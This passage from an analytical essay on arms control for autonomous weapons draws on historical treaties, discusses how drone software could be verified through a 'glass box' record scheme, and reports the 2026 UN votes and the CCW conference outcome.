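In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to technology with both civilian and military uses. They argue that states can still agree to limit such technology, but that the difficulty depends on how easily inspectors can tell the military version from the civilian one and how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy. If the two versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is widely used, a close look exposes many other secrets. Agreement is hardest when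 both are true.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared past successes and failures of arms control. They think states are more willing to limit a weapon that seems horrible and has little military value. Whether the limit holds depends on how clear it is, whether states can verify compliance, and how many countries have to take part.

A clear limit helps because each side can see when the other has crossed it. In the first year of the Second World War, Britain and Germany largely kept to an informal limit against bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and the limit broke down.

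### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began a new race to build battleships. By 1921 Japan was spending about a third of its government budget on its navy. In February 1922 the three countries, with France and Italy, agreed to limit their fleets of battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The countries also scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and agreed to build almost no new ones for ten years.

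The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed any. A battleship took years to build in a coastal shipyard, looked nothing like a merchant ship, and was of little use until it put to sea. Foreign naval attachés could count battleships without learning much else. Few weapons would be easier to limit than battleships by the criteria of Coe and Vaynman and of Vaynman and Volpe.

Some countries still cheated. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons per ship, and observers could not judge a ship's tonnage accurately from a distance. These violations did little damage because a cruiser 10 per cent over the limit could not change the balance between fleets, whereas a secret battleship might have.

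The treaty also made surprise attack harder. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. This left the American fleet without a strong base near Japan, so Japan could feel safe with a smaller fleet. In Jervis's terms, the agreement strengthened the defender. American codebreakers also helped the negotiations by reading the telegrams in which Tokyo told its delegates they could accept 60 per cent of American strength if they could not get 70.

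Navies shifted their competition to the ships that the treaty restricted less. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies built many cruisers of the maximum size until a further treaty in 1930 limited the number too. Japan converted two of its cancelled capital ships into the aircraft carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

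Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan's leaders openly rejected a fleet smaller than America's, and none of the other countries was willing to force them to stay, so better verification would not have saved the treaty. It had saved a great deal of money for more than a decade, but it could not keep the peace once Japan wanted an empire more than the agreement.

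### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol that forbids states to use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite it because governments acted before armies had used these lasers widely.

Blinding lasers were close to deployment in 1995. The Chinese manufacturer Norinco was advertising one, the ZM-87, at arms fairs. The United States had developed a rifle-mounted laser, which it cancelled that October. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

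The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and inspectors would find it hard to tell a banned laser from a permitted one. A laser that measures the distance to a tank can also blind the crew. The protocol permits this if the blinding is incidental to a legitimate military use, so whether a laser is banned depends on why engineers designed it. The Geneva characterisation of autonomous weapons depends on what a weapon can do, which is harder for a manufacturer to explain away.

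Scharre and Lamberth's test suggests why the ban has held despite this weakness. Many people found deliberate blinding especially cruel, and armies didn't need it because a soldier close enough to blind an enemy could usually shoot them instead. Breaking the ban would therefore have brought condemnation for a small advantage.

Many people find autonomous weapons horrible, as they do blinding lasers, but autonomous weapons are much more useful to armies. Jamming a drone's radio link doesn't stop it if it can finish its attack without one, and Russia and Ukraine have both worked hard to get that ability. The ban on blinding lasers is therefore a poor guide to whether armies would give up autonomous weapons in general. It is a better precedent for banning particular types that armies value less.

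### A setting that inspectors cannot see

An autonomous drone may differ from a remotely controlled one only by a software setting, so inspecting the hardware would not be enough to tell them apart. Inspectors would learn more by reading the software, but an army has good reason to refuse, because the program may show which vehicles the drone recognises, which it confuses and how it responds to jamming. An enemy with that information could paint its vehicles to fool the drone or build a better jammer. This is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because inspectors would need to see the very information an enemy most wants.

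Even if inspectors had complete access to a weapon's software, the army could load a different program the day after they approved it. A government could fit each drone with a sealed chip that blocks unapproved software. But in a war, engineers may need to rewrite the software every few weeks, and few armies would let a foreign official delay the change. The chips also would not reveal undeclared drones built without them.

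States could make compliance with the rule easier to inspect by banning something physical, such as an onboard computer powerful enough to recognise targets. But military and civilian drones use similar computers to navigate without satellites and avoid trees, so the ban would also rule out many uses that nobody objects to. Autonomous weapons are close to the worst case on Vaynman and Volpe's two measures, because the permitted and forbidden versions look alike and the technology is spread through both armed forces and civilian industry.

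### The glass box

Mark Gubrud, an American physicist, and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking what armies had done with their weapons, instead of what the weapons could do. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), they described a tamper-proof record of each attack, which they called a "glass box". Both men campaign for a ban. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, what the operator did, and the commands sent to the weapon.
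2. A program turns the record into a hash, a short string of digits that works like a fingerprint. Changing one pixel of the video would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash.
3. The army keeps the record and sends the hash, with the time, to a treaty organisation.
4. If another state complains about an attack, or if the organisation picks one at random, the army has to hand over that record.
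5. Inspectors recalculate the hash. If it matches the one they received earlier, nobody has changed the record since then.

The scheme's main attraction is that states keep most of their secrets. The treaty organisation would hold millions of hashes that are useless to an enemy, and would see video of only a few attacks, perhaps months later. Recording is also practical, since Ukrainian drone units already upload video of their strikes to earn points they exchange for equipment.

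Random checks could deter an army from breaking the rules often. Suppose it reports 1,000 attacks, 50 of which had no human approval and so have no valid record. If inspectors choose 30 attacks at random and ask for the record of each, they have about a 79 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 50.

A matching hash shows that the record existed when the army sent the hash and has not changed since, but it does not show that the record was true. An army can evade the scheme in several ways.

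| Evasion | Why the record may not expose it | What might |
|---|---|---|
| Using drones that it never declared | There is no record to check | Wreckage, witnesses or the victim's own video |
| Having an operator approve whatever the software suggests | The approval is real | Decision times, if the operator approves every target within half a second |
| Making a false video before sending the hash | The hash matches the false video | A deadline of seconds, which leaves little time for forgery |
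| Claiming that jamming cut off the recording | The record ends before the attack | Comparing how often other units report lost links |

Requiring an army to send hashes of its records within seconds makes forgery harder, but the treaty organisation could then see when and how often the army was attacking, and a spy there could pass this on. Sending one hash for the whole day's records would reveal less, but would give the army all day to forge them.

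Jamming is the hardest of these problems because it is so common. If a drone loses contact three seconds before impact, the station's records can still show that an operator had chosen the truck it hit. If the link fails while the drone is only searching an area, the station has no record of what it did next. The drone could record its own decisions, but the recording is usually destroyed with the drone.

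The glass box can provide evidence that a person chose a particular target, but it cannot show that the drone was unable to choose one itself, which is what matters under the Geneva characterisation. The scheme could therefore support a rule on how armies use these weapons, but not a ban on owning them.

### Bans, limits and incident agreements

A complete ban would serve all three of Schelling and Halperin's aims if everyone obeyed it. But a state that obeyed would be at a disadvantage against one that cheated, and cheating could be as easy as loading new software. The advantage from cheating would be greatest in a war, when inspectors would be least able to visit.

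Most treaty supporters want a mixture of bans and limits. At the September talks, Switzerland's delegate described a "two-tier approach", with "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, as well as those that target people directly.

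Armies have little use for autonomous weapons whose behavior they cannot predict, so they would lose little if these were banned. Like the ban on blinding lasers, such a ban might hold without inspectors. But commanders could disagree in good faith about whether a weapon is predictable enough for unfamiliar terrain. Weapons that target people are easier to define, but they are more useful to armies because infantry are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine.

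Limits on use allow armies to own autonomous weapons but restrict when and where the weapons may attack. States find such rules easier to accept in peacetime than to follow in war. In 1936 the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not normally sink a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were safe. To obey, a submarine had to surface and risk being rammed or shot. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. States would face similar pressure to abandon a limit on autonomous attacks if obeying it made their drones easy to jam.

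Confidence-building measures are less demanding than limits on weapons. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modeled it on a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose warships had been shadowing and sometimes colliding with each other. The two navies agreed to keep their distance, use common signals and stop simulating attacks on each other's ships. Naval officers met every year to discuss complaints. Dangerous encounters became less frequent, although better relations in the 1970s probably helped.

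A similar agreement for drones could set minimum distances and signals, and give each military someone to call after a malfunction. Neither side would have to inspect the other's software, because both could use radar to check whether a drone had come too close. If the two swarms described earlier had been kept farther apart, their operators would have had more time before the first collision. The minimum distance would also give each side some warning of a deliberate attack, because it could see the other's swarm come too close.

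Such an agreement depends on both sides wanting to avoid a clash. A government that wants to provoke its rival could send a drone across the line and blame a software fault. The sailors of 1972 could use their judgement when a situation did not fit the rules, whereas engineers would have to program the rules into each drone in advance. The agreement would serve the first of Schelling and Halperin's aims without limiting the arms race, either in the number of weapons or in their cost, which is one reason rivals might accept it.

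### The vote of October 2026

Austria and ten other countries brought the issue to the UN General Assembly in 2023, partly because many states do not belong to the CCW. Kmentt (2026), the Austrian ambassador who worked on the General Assembly resolutions, complained in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini Symposium* that the treaty's membership is still far from universal, especially in Asia. The General Assembly includes every UN member and decides by vote, so no single country can block a resolution, but its resolutions do not oblige states to limit any weapon.

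The resolutions have become more demanding. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, warned of an arms race and of "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts" in a resolution it approved by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked the CCW only to finish its draft elements "with a view to future negotiations".

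On 29 October 2026 the committee went further and called for negotiations on rules, approving the resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained.

Support therefore grew slightly as the request became stronger. The total is still weak evidence of whether a treaty would restrain the states in an arms race. A country without autonomous weapons loses nothing by voting for a resolution, and several of the countries that would have to give something up voted against it.

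### What the governments want

The United States wants to keep the issue in the CCW and opposes a binding treaty. At a meeting to prepare for the November conference, its delegate called the CCW "the best and most credible forum", according to another automatic United Nations transcript. The delegate argued it brings together the necessary expertise and "all of the key countries". In October the United States proposed a five-year process to develop a non-binding instrument.

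Russia also prefers the CCW. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the expert group "the best forum" for discussing military AI. At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate defended "the legitimate defense interests" of states and complained that some countries and campaigners were using humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to demand bans. The delegate offered only to continue discussing "separate questions" about autonomous weapons and argued that existing law was enough for conventional weapons if states obeyed it.

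Both governments praise a forum in which either can block a decision. They may still be sincere, because a treaty without the main military powers would not limit the most dangerous weapons. Japan, which has been friendlier to new rules, made a similar point about including the "major players".

China has kept its position more flexible. Its delegate said it favoured "setting up new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies" and hoped for "a commonly acceptable plan of work". Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told AFP that China supports a binding instrument only when conditions have matured. She called this calculated ambiguity. China can present itself as supporting a treaty as long as it alone decides when the conditions are right.

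Israel voted against the October resolution. It has long argued in Geneva that the existing laws of war are enough and that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. It also makes and exports some of the best-known weapons that a treaty would cover, including the Harpy.

Ukraine has the most immediate reason to want autonomous weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". But Ukraine's delegates defended the list of measures for human control at the September 2026 talks. Ukraine can consistently hold both positions if it expects to keep its own weapons within those limits, but a country fighting a larger invader has little reason to accept a limit that the invader rejects.

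Treaty supporters wanted the conference to start negotiating. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 countries that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 supporters a year later. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a negotiating mandate would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", and called this a legal, ethical and moral imperative. Panama objected that some states used consensus "as a power of a veto". Sri Lanka also asked for a binding instrument, annual reviews of the convention's progress, and ways to monitor military uses of AI.

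Supporters of rules asked for different things. In October, France was one of 50 countries that called human control over the use of force urgent. It told the preparatory meeting that it hoped for a mandate "to discuss a future instrument", which is much weaker than a mandate to negotiate a binding one.

### The November conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged them in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference open negotiations.

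The talks overran into the early hours of 21 November. Delegates agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument within two years. According to Anews, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference did not adopt a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

| | Time allowed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' request | 1 year | Yes |
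| American proposal | 5 years | No |
| Conference decision | 2 years | Undecided |

*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) set out what Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots were requesting before the conference. The agreed timetable is closer to the campaigners' than to Washington's. Whether the rules will be legally binding matters more, and either side could still prevail on that.

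Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

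Before the conference, Russia had tried to prevent the European Union from using it to denounce the war in Ukraine, and had disputed the right of outside organisations to speak at CCW meetings. Nakamitsu said afterwards that procedural disagreements had kept the conference from reviewing how well states were following the treaty's existing rules. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) quotes her as calling this "very unfortunate". The missed review is a bad sign for new rules that would need more checking than the existing ones.

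The two years end in late 2028, when the CCW's members will again need consensus to adopt anything. Countries that want a treaty sooner could write one outside the CCW, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The rules would be stricter, but the United States, Russia and Israel would not join. Such rules can weaken when a threatening neighbour has not accepted them. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, decided to leave the mine-ban treaty, which Russia had never joined.
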